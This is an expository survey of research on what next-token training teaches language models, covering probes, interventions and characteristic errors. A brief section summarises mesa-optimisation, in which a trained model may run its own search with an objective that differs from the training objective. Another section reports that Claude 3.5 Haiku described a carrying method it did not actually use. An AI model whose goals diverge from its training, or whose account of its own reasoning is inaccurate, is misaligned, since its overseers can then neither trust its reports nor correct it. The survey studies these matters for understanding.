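Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, looked for this effect in transformers that fill in hidden tokens, as BERT does. They used artificial text, for which they could calculate the lowest possible loss. To test what the networks had learned, they froze the weights and trained a linear classifier on the internal vectors. One task was to recover a grammatical category that the text did not state.

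A normally trained network with a loss of 3.204 reached 89.9% on this task. Liu and colleagues trained another network of the same size with an added objective designed to make its vectors less useful, and it reached 83.1% with a loss of 3.206. They also tested a lookup table whose vectors were the correct probabilities. It had the lowest possible loss, 3.196, but reached only 71.2%. The correct probabilities therefore carried less usable information about the grammar than either network's internal vectors.

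The adversarial network is an artificial case, but ordinary random variation can also have large effects. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) trained 278 small transformers on the same data, changing only the initial weights and the order of the examples. The data were statements about the geometry of 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them, and each city was identified by an arbitrary code. They then fine-tuned every model to compute angles between lines joining pairs of cities. The four cities in each fine-tuning example were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere, while the test examples mixed the two groups.

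The final pre-training losses were all within a 5% band, but accuracy on the mixed questions ranged from 7% to 50%. Lower loss was only weakly associated with higher accuracy (a correlation of −0.41). Only 2 of the 27 models with the lowest loss were among the 15 that did best on the mixed test. Accuracy on unmixed questions predicted mixed-test accuracy no better, since the median model scored 89% on the unmixed questions and many high scorers failed the mixed test.

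Yang and Park then tried to transfer the ability from one of the best models to two poor ones. Training the poor models to match the good model's next-token probabilities brought their predictions closer together, but left their accuracy after fine-tuning at about 7%. Training them to match its internal vectors at the fifth of six layers, and continuing to do so during fine-tuning, raised their accuracy to 28% and 27%. The same method improved the 160-million-parameter version of Pythia, a family of open language models, from 25.6% to 40.3% on questions that require combining two facts. The city models are tiny and their task is artificial, but this is direct evidence that models with similar predictions can differ internally in ways that affect their accuracy after fine-tuning.

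*Nexus* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that two next-token models with almost the same loss can differ in ability, even without fine-tuning. The paper compares two 3-billion-parameter models trained on the same data, one with the standard optimiser AdamW and one with a modified version called Nexus. An optimiser is the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights. The loss was 1.606 with AdamW and 1.602 with Nexus, but accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, was 44% with AdamW and 59% with Nexus. The average over eight benchmarks rose less, from 37.1% to 40.3%, and one of the eight scores fell. At 1 billion parameters, the losses were identical and the GSM8K gain was two points. These results come from a private dataset and need independent replication.

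Weight decay, an ordinary training setting that shrinks the weights slightly at each step, can also affect what the model does. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) compares models that differ only in this setting. Models with lower loss tended to reason better after fine-tuning, but some with similar losses differed in accuracy, and some with lower loss did worse.

Other researchers report a much tighter link. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) relies, without testing it, on a 2025 finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that models trained on the same data have the same capabilities whenever they have the same loss, even if their size, architecture or tokeniser differs. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) reports that a single curve relates loss to benchmark performance across many model sizes and training set-ups. For the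 harder benchmarks, however, the paper measures how well a model predicts the text of the correct answer, which is very close to measuring the loss again.

Most of these findings are compatible. Average benchmark scores can closely follow the loss across a wide range of models even if particular skills vary among models with nearly equal losses. Yang and Park also chose a test that differs from the fine-tuning data, where variation is most likely. The Nexus result is harder to reconcile with a strict rule that equal loss means equal capability, because the data and architecture were the same and GSM8K is a standard benchmark.

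### What selects one solution

Many functions fit the training data about equally well, and which one training finds depends partly on the architecture. *Rule Extrapolation in Language Models* (Mészáros, Ujváry and colleagues, 2024) repeats the a's and b's experiment with several architectures and five other artificial languages. Each language has two rules, and each test prompt breaks one of them. The table gives the share of completions that kept the other rule, for a transformer, an LSTM (a type of recurrent network), the state-space model Mamba, and a baseline that picks tokens at random.

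| Training strings | Rule tested | LSTM | Mamba | Transformer | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start with b, even number of a's | Even number of a's | 86% | 59% | 45% | 50% |
| b's, then an even number of a's | Even number of a's | 100% | 96% | 7% | 50% |
| a's, then equally many b's | Equal counts | 38% | 30% | 66% | 15% |
| Nested brackets and parentheses | Brackets nested and paired | 54% | 64% | 98% | 13% |
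| a's, b's, then c's in equal numbers | Equal counts | 7% | 10% | 19% | 0.3% |
| Paired brackets and parentheses | Brackets paired | 100% | 68% | 98% | 13% |

No architecture was best on every language. On the original language of a's and b's, the transformer followed the counting rule most often, even though its loss was slightly higher than the other two architectures'. It did badly on the two even-number languages, but it failed on ordinary prompts there too, so unfamiliar prompts were not the only problem. Mészáros and colleagues report the highest accuracy each network reached during training and count only completions that finish. Those choices may explain why their transformer scored 66% when Reizinger and colleagues found 43.7%.

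The optimiser also affects which solution training finds. Liu and colleagues studied a preference for flat solutions, whose weights can change a little without raising the loss much. Because text has entropy, individual examples keep changing the weights even after the average loss reaches its minimum. Liu and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, this noise makes a simple optimiser move through solutions with equally low loss towards flatter ones. In their experiments, the deliberately damaged network was more than twice as sharp as the normal one by their measure, and flatter networks generally did better on later tasks. The proof assumes very small steps from a point where the loss is already minimal, so it explains only part of what happens in real training.

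Chen and colleagues offer a different explanation for Nexus. Weights that give a low average loss over maths, code and other text may be close to the best weights for each kind of text, or they may be a compromise far from all of them. Weights that are close are more likely to suit a new task as well. Nexus takes several small steps on a copy of the model, one batch of text at a time, and uses the total movement to update the real model. This favours weights at which different batches produce similar changes. When Chen and colleagues strengthened the effect too much, the loss rose to 1.622 and most of the benefit disappeared.

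Even with the architecture and optimiser fixed, chance affects the result. When Yang and Park combined the initial weights of ten runs with one another's data orders, neither the weights nor the order alone predicted a good result. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025), changing either the initial weights or the data order could alter accuracy on unfamiliar inputs by more than 90 percentage points without affecting accuracy on familiar ones. *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly* (2024) reports that transformers could add 100-digit numbers almost perfectly, but that their accuracy varied greatly with the random seed.

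The rules that compete during training are easier to see in grammar. To turn "The dog that can swim will bark" into a question, an English speaker moves "will", the main clause's auxiliary verb, to the front. A network could instead learn to move the first auxiliary verb, "can". This rule works for simpler sentences. In *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024), the training loss was consistent across seeds, but some runs settled on one rule while others kept switching between the grammatical rule and the word-order rule. Recurrent networks also varied in *Does syntax need to grow on trees?* (2020), where networks that differed only in their seed got the first word of new questions right between 17% and 90% of the time.

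A preference for simple functions may explain some of these results. Mészáros and colleagues tracked the probabilities of all eight-letter strings while a transformer learned the a's and b's. The model first gave more probability to strings with every a before every b, and only later to those with equal counts. They compare this to an ideal predictor, based on Ray Solomonoff's work, that gives every possible explanation of the data a starting weight of 2^(−K), where K is the length in bits of the shortest program for that explanation. An explanation that needs 10 more bits starts with about a thousandth of the weight. Nobody can run this predictor, because no program can calculate K in general, but Mészáros and colleagues argue that it too would learn the easier ordering rule first.

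Reizinger and colleagues cite further evidence of a preference for simplicity, including findings that neural networks learn roughly linear functions before more complex ones. But how simple a procedure is depends on the programming language. Checking whether a number is even takes one line of ordinary code, yet the transformer handled the even-number rules worst. Reizinger and colleagues suggest measuring a procedure's complexity by how compactly it can be written in RASP, the language based on transformer operations. By that measure, a model that prefers simple procedures is partly preferring those that its architecture makes easy.

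### The training objective and the learned procedure

Gradient descent uses the loss to adjust the weights, but the loss is not part of the function that the weights define. When a trained model generates new text, there is no actual next token to compare with its output, so the code does not calculate a loss. The forward pass does not need to represent a loss either.

Hubinger and colleagues drew this distinction in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). They point out that training optimises every machine learning system for something, but the system itself may not optimise for anything, in the sense of pursuing a goal. They call the learning algorithm the base optimiser, because it searches through possible weights for ones that score well on the training objective. If a trained network also runs a search of its own, for example through possible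 plans, they call it a mesa-optimiser. The objective of its search may differ from the base optimiser's.

A model trained to predict the moves in records of chess games could lower its loss by using a table of common openings, rules of thumb, or a search for the move most likely to win. The objective of that search would be to win the game rather than to predict the next move. Many learned procedures, such as the trigonometric method that small networks learn for modular addition, involve no search.

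Training a model on prediction therefore does not show that the model has prediction, or anything else, as a goal. Hubinger and colleagues supply definitions and ask when learned optimisers might arise, but their 2019 paper contains no evidence about present models. In later experiments, Reizinger and colleagues tested whether transformers kept a counting rule, and Yang and Park tested whether they could answer new geometry questions, but neither group tested for goals. Their results show that a low average loss cannot rule out an unexpected procedure, especially one that affects only rare prompts. Finding such a procedure requires either examining the model's internal computation or testing the model on prompts where the possible procedures would give different answers.

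## What have researchers found inside trained models?

Anyone who has a model's weights can record every vector it computes, so researchers can directly test the mechanism claim that the model uses only shallow word statistics. One well-tested counterexample is enough to refute the claim for that model, although much of the model's other computation could still be shallow.

Most of the studies use two techniques, probes and interventions. A probe is a small separate model that researchers train to recover some fact, such as where a piece is on a board, from the vectors at one layer. If the probe succeeds on new examples, the vectors contain the information, but the network may not use it. An intervention tests whether it does. Researchers change the vectors to encode a different fact, run the remaining layers, and check whether the output changes to match.

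### A board inside an Othello player

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board, and each move flips some of the opponent's discs. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small GPT to predict the next move in records of games, where each token names a square. The model receives no rules or picture of the board, and a disc can change colour many times, yet the moves it predicts are reliably legal.

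Li and colleagues trained probes to recover the contents of all 64 squares. A linear probe, which can only take weighted sums, did poorly, but a non-linear probe was highly accurate. They then edited the vectors to encode a different board, and the model's predicted moves changed accordingly.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that a model trained on Othello games encodes each disc as "mine" or "yours" instead of black or white. Because the model plays black and white on alternate turns, a probe for colour would have to combine "mine or yours" with whose turn it is, which no weighted sum can do. A linear probe for mine, yours and empty works well, and adding a suitable vector to the model's activations is enough to change its moves. According to *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*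 (2023), such a probe succeeds even on a model with one layer, so an accurate probe doesn't imply an elaborate computation.

Later tests showed that the board representation was fragile, especially when different boards allow the same next moves. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, traced this to the training signal. Linear probes recovered squares that affected which moves were legal next more accurately than squares that didn't, and the gap widened in deeper layers.

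To find out why, Rofin and colleagues trained the same model twice with the same random seed and data order. In the second run, they split every weight update into three parts. The first came from predicting the next move, and the second came from predicting later moves, which draw on the current position through attention. The third came from everything else, which affects the current position because all positions share the same weights. The first part helped the model learn the relevant squares but had no measurable effect on the others. The model learned the other squares from the second and third parts, so it represents them less reliably.

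### Addition on a clock face

In modular addition, numbers wrap around after some value p, like the hours on a clock. With p = 12, 9 + 7 = 4. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained small transformers on this task and worked out the complete algorithm they had learned. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) sets out its steps:

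1. The network converts each input into the position of a clock hand. For a, this is cos(ωa) and sin(ωa), where ω = 2πk/p for some whole number k.
2. It adds the two angles, using identities such as cos(ω(a + b)) = cos(ωa)cos(ωb) − sin(ωa)sin(ωb).
3. It scores each possible answer c by cos(ω(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is correct.

For p = 12 and k = 1, 9 is at 270° and 7 is at 210°. The angles add up to 480°, which is one full turn plus 120°, the position of 4. The answer 4 therefore scores 1, but its neighbours 3 and 5 score almost as high, at 0.87. Adding the scores for k = 5 gives 4 a total of 2 and every other answer at most 1. The trained networks typically combine three to eight such frequencies.

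Nanda and colleagues confirmed the algorithm by examining the weights and by removing particular frequencies from the network. They also used it to explain grokking, in which a network suddenly starts to answer new questions correctly long after it has memorised the training examples. The trigonometric circuit grew gradually while the network still relied on memorised answers, and the memorising components disappeared later.

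Other networks solve the same problem differently. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reviews earlier work in which changing the training settings produced a different mechanism. This fits the evidence that networks can reach a low loss on the same task using different procedures.

Networks trained on modular multiplication at first appeared to use every frequency at once, with no tidy solution. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) argues that they looked unstructured because researchers had analysed them with the wrong transform. Modulo 7, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3. For example, 6 is 3³ and 4 is 3⁴. Multiplying them adds the exponents to give 3⁷, and since exponents wrap around after 6, the answer is 3¹ = 3. When researchers analyse the network's embeddings in terms of these exponents, they need only a few frequencies to describe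 them, and the network turns out to reduce multiplication to addition.

### Keeping track of a hidden state

The loss rewards inferring an unstated context, such as whether a scene takes place in a bar. *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) tests whether transformers make such inferences on artificial data. A process with a few hidden states produces the tokens, which are all the model receives. An ideal predictor would keep a probability for each hidden state and update it by Bayes' rule after every token.

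A belief about three hidden states consists of three probabilities that add up to 1, so it corresponds to a point in a triangle. For one of the processes in the study, the points reachable by updating form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. The paper reports that a linear projection of the model's residual stream (the vector at each position, to which every layer adds its result) contains nearly the same fractal, and that the match was closer when the loss was lower. This is strong evidence that the information is present, since a random projection would be very unlikely to reproduce such an intricate shape, but a projection alone cannot establish that the model uses the information.

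### Rhymes and sums in Claude 3.5 Haiku

These networks are tiny, and their tasks have known solutions. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. Individual units in such a model usually respond to several unrelated things, so they trained a replacement for the feed-forward layers. The replacement has 30 million units, called features, many of which correspond to a recognisable concept. The researchers traced which features influenced which others on each prompt, then tested the resulting hypotheses by suppressing or strengthening features in the original model.

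Lindsey and colleagues prompted a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Features for "Dallas" activated features for "Texas", which helped produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features, the model's output changed to "Sacramento". They also found a direct route from "Dallas" to "Austin", so both a two-step inference and a simple association contributed to the answer.

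Lindsey and colleagues also prompted the model to complete a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model wrote the first word of the second line. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features there, the model wrote a line ending in "habit", with different words leading up to it. In a random sample of 25 poems, they injected features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the model ended the line with the injected word 70% of the time. They found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they investigated. In the other half, the model may not have planned, or the replacement may have lacked the relevant features.

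To add 36 and 59, the model uses two paths at once. One estimates the sum at around 92. The other uses features that act as a lookup table, so that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a result ending in 5. Together they give 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model generated a description of the school method of adding the ones and carrying the 1. Lindsey and colleagues found no such procedure, so a model's explanation of its arithmetic is poor evidence of how it does the arithmetic.

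The model also uses the 6-and-9 feature outside written sums. For example, the feature is active in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The first volume came out in 1960, so the publication year of volume 36 is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When researchers replaced the feature with one for 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998 instead. A table of which words follow "36" and "59" would not explain this, because the citation is not written as a sum and doesn't contain 1959.

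### Counting characters

Many texts, such as old emails and source code, have a maximum line width. To predict a line break in one, a model has to count the characters in the current line even though its input consists of whole tokens. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026, first published in October 2025), Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. In one example with a 50-character limit, the line so far has 42 characters. A space and "tin" would bring it to 46, but a space and "aluminum" would bring it to 51, so the model has to start a new line before "aluminum".

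Gurnee and colleagues found that the average vectors for the character counts from 1 to 150 lie along a twisting curve, or manifold, almost all of which fits into six dimensions. The curve makes neighbouring counts easier to tell apart than a single direction would, and it takes up much less of the vector than a separate direction for each count. Another curve represents the line width. Attention heads rotate one curve relative to the other, so that a query and a key match strongly when the count and the line width differ by a certain amount. Several heads, each tuned to a different gap, together estimate how many characters remain. Later layers compare this estimate with the length of the likely next word.

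When Gurnee and colleagues removed the dimensions that encode the count, the loss rose substantially only where the next token was a line break. Replacing the vectors for one count with those for another changed where the model broke the line. They also used their explanation to find "visual illusions", sequences of characters that disrupt the count. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* applies the same set-up to openly available models and finds that size alone doesn't determine how well a model predicts line breaks.

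Counting characters is simple, but it is part of ordinary text prediction, so it is a problem for the mechanism claim. The model learned a geometric procedure for a task that might seem to need only familiarity with where lines usually end.

### Words the model might say later

In July 2026, Gurnee and other researchers at Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study of Claude models including Sonnet 4.5. Their main tool, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change to a vector in the middle of the model affects the model's later outputs. For layer ℓ, they calculate

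J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

where h_ℓ,t is the vector at position t, and h_final,t′ is the last layer's vector at the same position or a later one. The average is over positions in 1,000 prompts. Multiplying an internal vector by J_ℓ and then by the model's final matrix gives a ranked list of words that the vector tends to make the model say, either immediately or later.

When Sonnet 4.5 was asked to count to five and introspect, it only counted to five. But in the intermediate layers, the lens showed words such as "halfway" and "done", which were in neither the prompt nor the answer. The paper uses "J-space" for vectors made up of a few of these word directions. When researchers suppressed the J-space, the model still wrote fluently and made many automatic inferences, but it struggled with more complex reasoning. According to Anthropic's summary, once the J-space contains "France",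 the model can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent.

The title refers to a theory from neuroscience in which the brain makes a small amount of information available to many processes at once. The paper claims a partial resemblance in function and takes no position on whether the model has experiences. Complex reasoning depended on intermediate concepts that didn't appear in the output, while abilities such as fluent grammar and the recall of simple facts didn't need them.

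### Two explanations of apparent planning

Researchers can often predict words several tokens ahead from a model's current vectors, but this does not mean that the model computed anything in order to help with those later tokens. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) compares two explanations. The first, pre-caching, is that the model computes something at one position because it will help at later positions, even if it doesn't help predict the next token. The second, the breadcrumbs hypothesis, is that what helps with the next token also happens to help with later ones.

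Wu and colleagues blocked the gradients from later tokens because those gradients train a model to pre-cache. In this "myopic" training, a model can still use vectors from earlier positions, but training never adjusts those vectors to improve later predictions. If pre-caching matters, a myopic model should do worse.

The researchers first built a task that requires a model to prepare for later positions. Each position receives a random number x, and the model must usually return x but sometimes return the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten positions. The easiest solution is to calculate sin(10x) at every position in advance and add up the stored results when the sum is needed. Using probes, they found that ordinary models did this. When the sum was required 30% of the time, the ordinary models' error was 0.003, compared with 1.03 for myopic models and 1.26 for a model that always outputs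 zero.

The result was different on ordinary text, where a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 had a loss of 3.28 with normal training and 3.40 with myopic training. A version that could not use earlier positions had a loss of 5.33, so the myopic model kept about 94% of the benefit of context. Wu and colleagues conclude that breadcrumbs explain most of what small language models do. They found that pre-caching mattered more as size increased, up to 2.8 billion parameters, although those larger models had been trained normally before the myopic training began.

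Later tests have had mixed results. Rofin and colleagues trained very small models on children's stories and found a much larger gap, with a loss of 2.53 under normal training and 3.29 under myopic training. Grammatical categories were equally easy to recover from both kinds of model, so pre-caching seems to matter for something other than simple syntax.

Rofin and colleagues also studied the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, an open model from Google. They removed one feature at a time and compared the effects on the next prediction and on later ones. Features that mainly affected later predictions contributed less to forecasts of up to five tokens ahead than features that mainly affected the next token. They call this strong evidence for breadcrumbs. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) finds that how far ahead a model encodes information depends on the task. Models trained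 on strings from an artificial grammar mostly encoded information about the next few tokens, while models trained to find paths encoded a good deal about tokens further ahead, even though next-token training can also fail at path-finding.

These results are consistent with the rhyme experiments, because an average over ordinary text is weak evidence about poems and the rhyme was more than five tokens away. The rhyme experiments are also compatible with breadcrumbs. A writer who plans to end a line with "rabbit" chooses the earlier words to suit it, so guessing the rhyme also helps to predict the start of the line. The interventions show that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses its early guess, but not which part of training taught it to make one. On present evidence, models sometimes plan, but most of their apparent foresight in ordinary text has a simpler explanation.

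### Arithmetic from many rules of thumb

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin et al., 2024) concludes that language models solve maths with a "bag of heuristics" rather than an algorithm, which seems to favour the mechanism claim. The heuristics are many narrow rules, each of which responds to a simple numerical pattern. For example, one unit raises the scores of "5", "05" and "005", and Nikankin and colleagues classify it partly as a detector for results between 4 and 6.

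Rules like this can give exact answers when enough of them overlap. Suppose one unit raises the scores of numbers from 90 to 99, and another raises the scores of numbers that end in 5. Neither unit performs addition, but only 95 gets a higher score from both. The model may still answer incorrectly if a rule is missing or too weak. Rules learned on two-digit numbers also may not work on six-digit ones, whereas a general addition algorithm would work on both.

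The two paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku are much closer to this picture than to the trigonometric algorithm. The model combines an approximate size with a memorised table of final digits, and Lindsey and colleagues describe these as heuristics. The small network that learned modular addition trained on only one problem, and continued long after it had memorised the examples. A language model's training text has sums scattered among everything else, and a set of rules that works for common sums removes most of the loss on them.

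These findings suggest that a language model can add correctly without having learned addition as a person would describe it. They give weaker support to the claim that the model uses only word statistics, because its rules apply to numerical properties such as size and final digit, and at least one of them works in citations and tables as well as in sums. The multiplication networks are another reason for caution, since they too appeared to lack a simple algorithm until researchers found the right description.

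### Taxi routes and orbits

A model can also predict well while seeming to have the wrong picture of the world. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa and colleagues trained transformers from scratch on taxi journeys through Manhattan. The models predicted the next turn from the origin, the destination and the turns so far. The routes were shortest paths, noisy versions of shortest paths, or random walks. The best model, trained on random walks, chose a legal turn 99% of the time.

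Next, Vafa and colleagues reconstructed the street map implied by each model's outputs. The maps looked little like Manhattan and contained streets that don't exist. When the researchers forced the taxi off course three quarters of the time, the routes became much worse. They also compared pairs of routes that reach the same intersection and have the same destination. A model with a coherent map should allow the same continuations after both routes, but these models often didn't. The researchers concluded that even the models that navigated well had incoherent maps.

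These tests all relied on outputs. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the vectors inside the random-walk model and found a much better map than its behaviour suggested. From these vectors, they could identify the taxi's current intersection with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections. To test whether the model used this information, they edited the vectors to place the taxi at a different intersection, from which a different turn led to the destination. The model took the new turn in 93% of 200 cases, compared with 8% when the edit used a random intersection.

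Beckmann and colleagues attribute most of the failures to the model representing the wrong current position. It represents 4,516 intersections in a vector of 1,600 numbers, so their representations overlap. When the model is far from the destination on a long journey, which is very rare in training, the signal for its current position weakens. Another intersection's representation can then become stronger, and the model takes a turn that would be legal there. Intersections with the same legal turns have similar representations, so many of these mistakes are harmless.

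They also tried to repair the model by adding the correct position after every move. This raised the share of forced-detour journeys that reached the destination from 63.1% to 71.9%, and the share of ordinary test journeys with no illegal turn from 91.5% to 97.3%. Losing track of position therefore causes some of the failures, but more than a quarter of the detour journeys failed even with the correction.

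The rescue applies only to the models trained on random walks. Beckmann and colleagues ran the same tests on models trained on the other routes:

| Training routes | Intersections identified reliably | Streets recovered by a probe | Test journeys with no illegal turn | Detour journeys completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 12.7% | 23.5% | 71.7% | 0.0% |
| Noisy shortest paths | 17.1% | 12.2% | 74.7% | 0.2% |
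| Random walks | 99.6% | 89.2% | 91.5% | 63.1% |

The shortest-path model was much smaller than the other two, which were the same size. Both models trained on near-direct routes had learned the direction of the destination but little of the map. Vafa and colleagues' conclusion still looks right for those two models. All three models had the same objective, so next-token prediction alone doesn't determine whether a model learns a map. Random walks visit streets that direct routes avoid, and training on them probably rewards a complete map more.

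In a second study, published in 2025, Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer that accurately predicted the orbits of simulated planets. When they fine-tuned it to output the force on each planet, its answers did not follow Newton's law of gravity, and the formulas that best fitted them changed from one sample of solar systems to another. Here too, the training task may not have required the law. A model can work out a planet's ellipse and speed from its earlier positions, then predict the next position by continuing along the ellipse, without representing a force. But the test is indirect, because fine-tuning can give very different results in models with similar predictions, as Yang and Park found with their city models.

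### How much of a model do these methods explain?

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their method gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from that quarter, and even in those cases the method explains only a small part of the computation. The replacement model also does not reproduce the original exactly. It takes the original's attention patterns as given, so it can miss steps that work by changing what the model attends to. A crucial step towards "large" seems to have worked this way in a French prompt asking for the opposite of "small".

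The other methods also have limits. A probe can find only what researchers think to look for. The Jacobian lens mainly covers concepts that correspond to a single token, and its output is hard to interpret in roughly the first third of the layers. Researchers often label features with automatically generated descriptions, and *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* reports cases in which these descriptions were wrong.

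When the methods fail, the mechanism remains unknown, but that doesn't show it is shallow. Several models use internal maps, counts or intermediate concepts, and researchers can change the output by editing them. These findings are enough to reject the mechanism claim in its general form, but they don't establish what share of a large model's answers depends on such structures.

Anthropic had post-trained the Claude models in these studies, so the structures found in them may not have come from next-token training alone. Character counting probably did come from that training, since even very small base models can predict line breaks, but the origin of rhyme planning is less clear. The Othello and taxi networks had no post-training, so their boards and maps came from learning to predict the next move.

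## Which errors come from training on prediction?

Training on prediction can explain a model's failures as well as its abilities. The best evidence comes from researchers who used the training objective to work out which errors to expect, then tested for them. But people also blame next-token prediction for errors that come from the generation loop, the tokeniser or the way developers grade models.

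### Ciphers and counting

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) reasoned that a model trained to predict internet text would depend on the statistics of that text even in tasks with a single right answer. They expected higher accuracy when the right answer is a likely piece of text and when the task is common online. They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven simple tasks, mostly asking for the answer directly.

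One task is to decode rot-13, a cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, so that "own" becomes "bja". The procedure is the same for every message. Some messages were likely sentences from a news site, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" The researchers made unlikely ones by replacing some of the words and shuffling the order, as in "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?"

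| Task | GPT-4, likely answer | GPT-4, unlikely answer |
|---|---|---|
| Decode rot-13 | 51% | 13% |
| Reverse the order of a list of words | 97% | 53% |
| Translate Pig Latin into English | 83% | 28% |
| Swap each "a", "an" or "the" with the word before it | 83% | 2% |
| Join the first letters of seven words | 76% | 67% |

McCoy and colleagues explain the pattern with Bayes' rule:

P(answer | input) ∝ P(input | answer) × P(answer)

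A model that has learned a cipher imperfectly gives some weight to several answers, so P(answer) can affect its output even though only one answer fits the coded message. Suppose that, from the letters "bjy" alone, the model gives "owl" nine times as much weight as "own", but that "own" is 1,000 times as common after "a bridge of their". Taken together, these make "own" about 111 times as likely as "owl". GPT-4 did decode "bjy" as "own". In a test using sentences with one odd word, both models produced the ordinary sentence more often than the correct one. McCoy and colleagues claim only that the errors look as if the models calculated Bayes' rule, not that they actually do so.

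How common a task is also affects accuracy. GPT-4 decoded 82% of messages with a shift of 1 and 76% with a shift of 3, the one Julius Caesar used, but only 2% with a shift of 2. It converted Celsius to Fahrenheit (multiply by 9/5 and add 32) with 33% accuracy, but got nothing right when the rule was to multiply by 7/5 and add 31. It sorted words into alphabetical order with 80% accuracy and into reverse order with 32%, but sorted numbers about equally well in both directions. Web text mentions alphabetical order about 150 times as often as its reverse, whereas the two orders for numbers are similarly common.

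When a model counts the items in a list, numbers that are common in text are more likely answers. In one example, GPT-4 correctly counted 30 letters, then gave 30 again for a list of 29. McCoy and colleagues separated the effect of a number's frequency from that of its size by comparing common numbers with those one and two higher or lower. Accuracy was much higher for the common numbers. For lists of 1 to 100 characters, GPT-4's accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.88 with the correct number's frequency in web text and 0.76 with its size.

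The models could spell almost every word in a separate test, so the use of tokens instead of letters does not explain these results. The training claim doesn't explain why GPT-4 did better with shifts of 1 and 3 than with rot-13, the most common shift in web text. GPT-4 had also been through post-training, whose influence the study did not measure. Even so, the predictions came from the training objective and held across very different tasks, which strongly supports the training claim. The support for the limits claim is weaker, since McCoy and colleagues say only that unlikely answers are harder for the models, not that they are impossible.

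McCoy, Yao and colleagues repeated some of the tests on o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024). Its accuracy on ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely. It also used more tokens of hidden reasoning when the answer was unlikely.

The effect of rare tasks shrank much more. When asked to join the second letters of words instead of the first, GPT-4 scored only 3%, while o1-preview scored 99.9%. o1-preview was less accurate on rare tasks only when the material was harder. For example, it sorted words that all begin with "i" less accurately in reverse alphabetical order than in alphabetical order. OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, and much stronger reasoning models have followed, so these figures don't show what current models can do.

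More recent work finds other effects of the training text. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) reports that inserting "Okay" at the start of the first or second paragraph of a base model's answer nearly doubled its accuracy on reasoning problems. The word moved the model's internal vectors towards those for reasoning passages in the training data. Inserting it at the third paragraph or later shifted the vectors only briefly and lowered accuracy. *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions* (2026) asks models to guess a cipher's shift when the text gives no useful evidence about it, so that the guesses reflect the model's baseline preference among the answers.

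Training on prediction makes a model prefer likely text whenever it is uncertain. The errors this causes decrease as the model becomes more certain of the procedure, and o1-preview's results suggest that post-training for reasoning can achieve much of this reduction. McCoy and colleagues suggest handing tasks prone to these errors to ordinary code, which would bypass the model's probabilities.

### A path through a star

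More training examples help with rare tasks, but in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) designed a task on which networks failed even after training on 200,000 examples of the same kind as the test examples.

The task uses a star-shaped graph, in which several arms lead out from a central node. The network receives the connections in shuffled order, along with the start (always the centre) and a goal at the end of one arm, and must output the path between them. Suppose one arm runs 7 → 12 → 40 → 3 and another runs 7 → 55 → 8 → 61. If the start is 7 and the goal is 61, the answer is 7, 55, 8, 61. This is easy to find by working backwards, because only 8 leads to 61, only 55 leads to 8, and only 7 leads to 55.

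Under teacher forcing, the network predicts each node from the correct nodes before it:

1. After 7, it has to predict 55. Two connections leave 7, so it must find out which arm ends at 61.
2. After 7, 55, it has to predict 8. Only one connection leaves 55, so it can look that up and ignore the goal.
3. After 7, 55, 8, it can find 61 in the same way.

Bachmann and Nagarajan call the look-up rule a "Clever Hans cheat", after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues. The rule is correct for every node except the first. Once the network has learned it, the loss on the later nodes is close to zero, so those nodes contribute almost no gradient for learning to plan.

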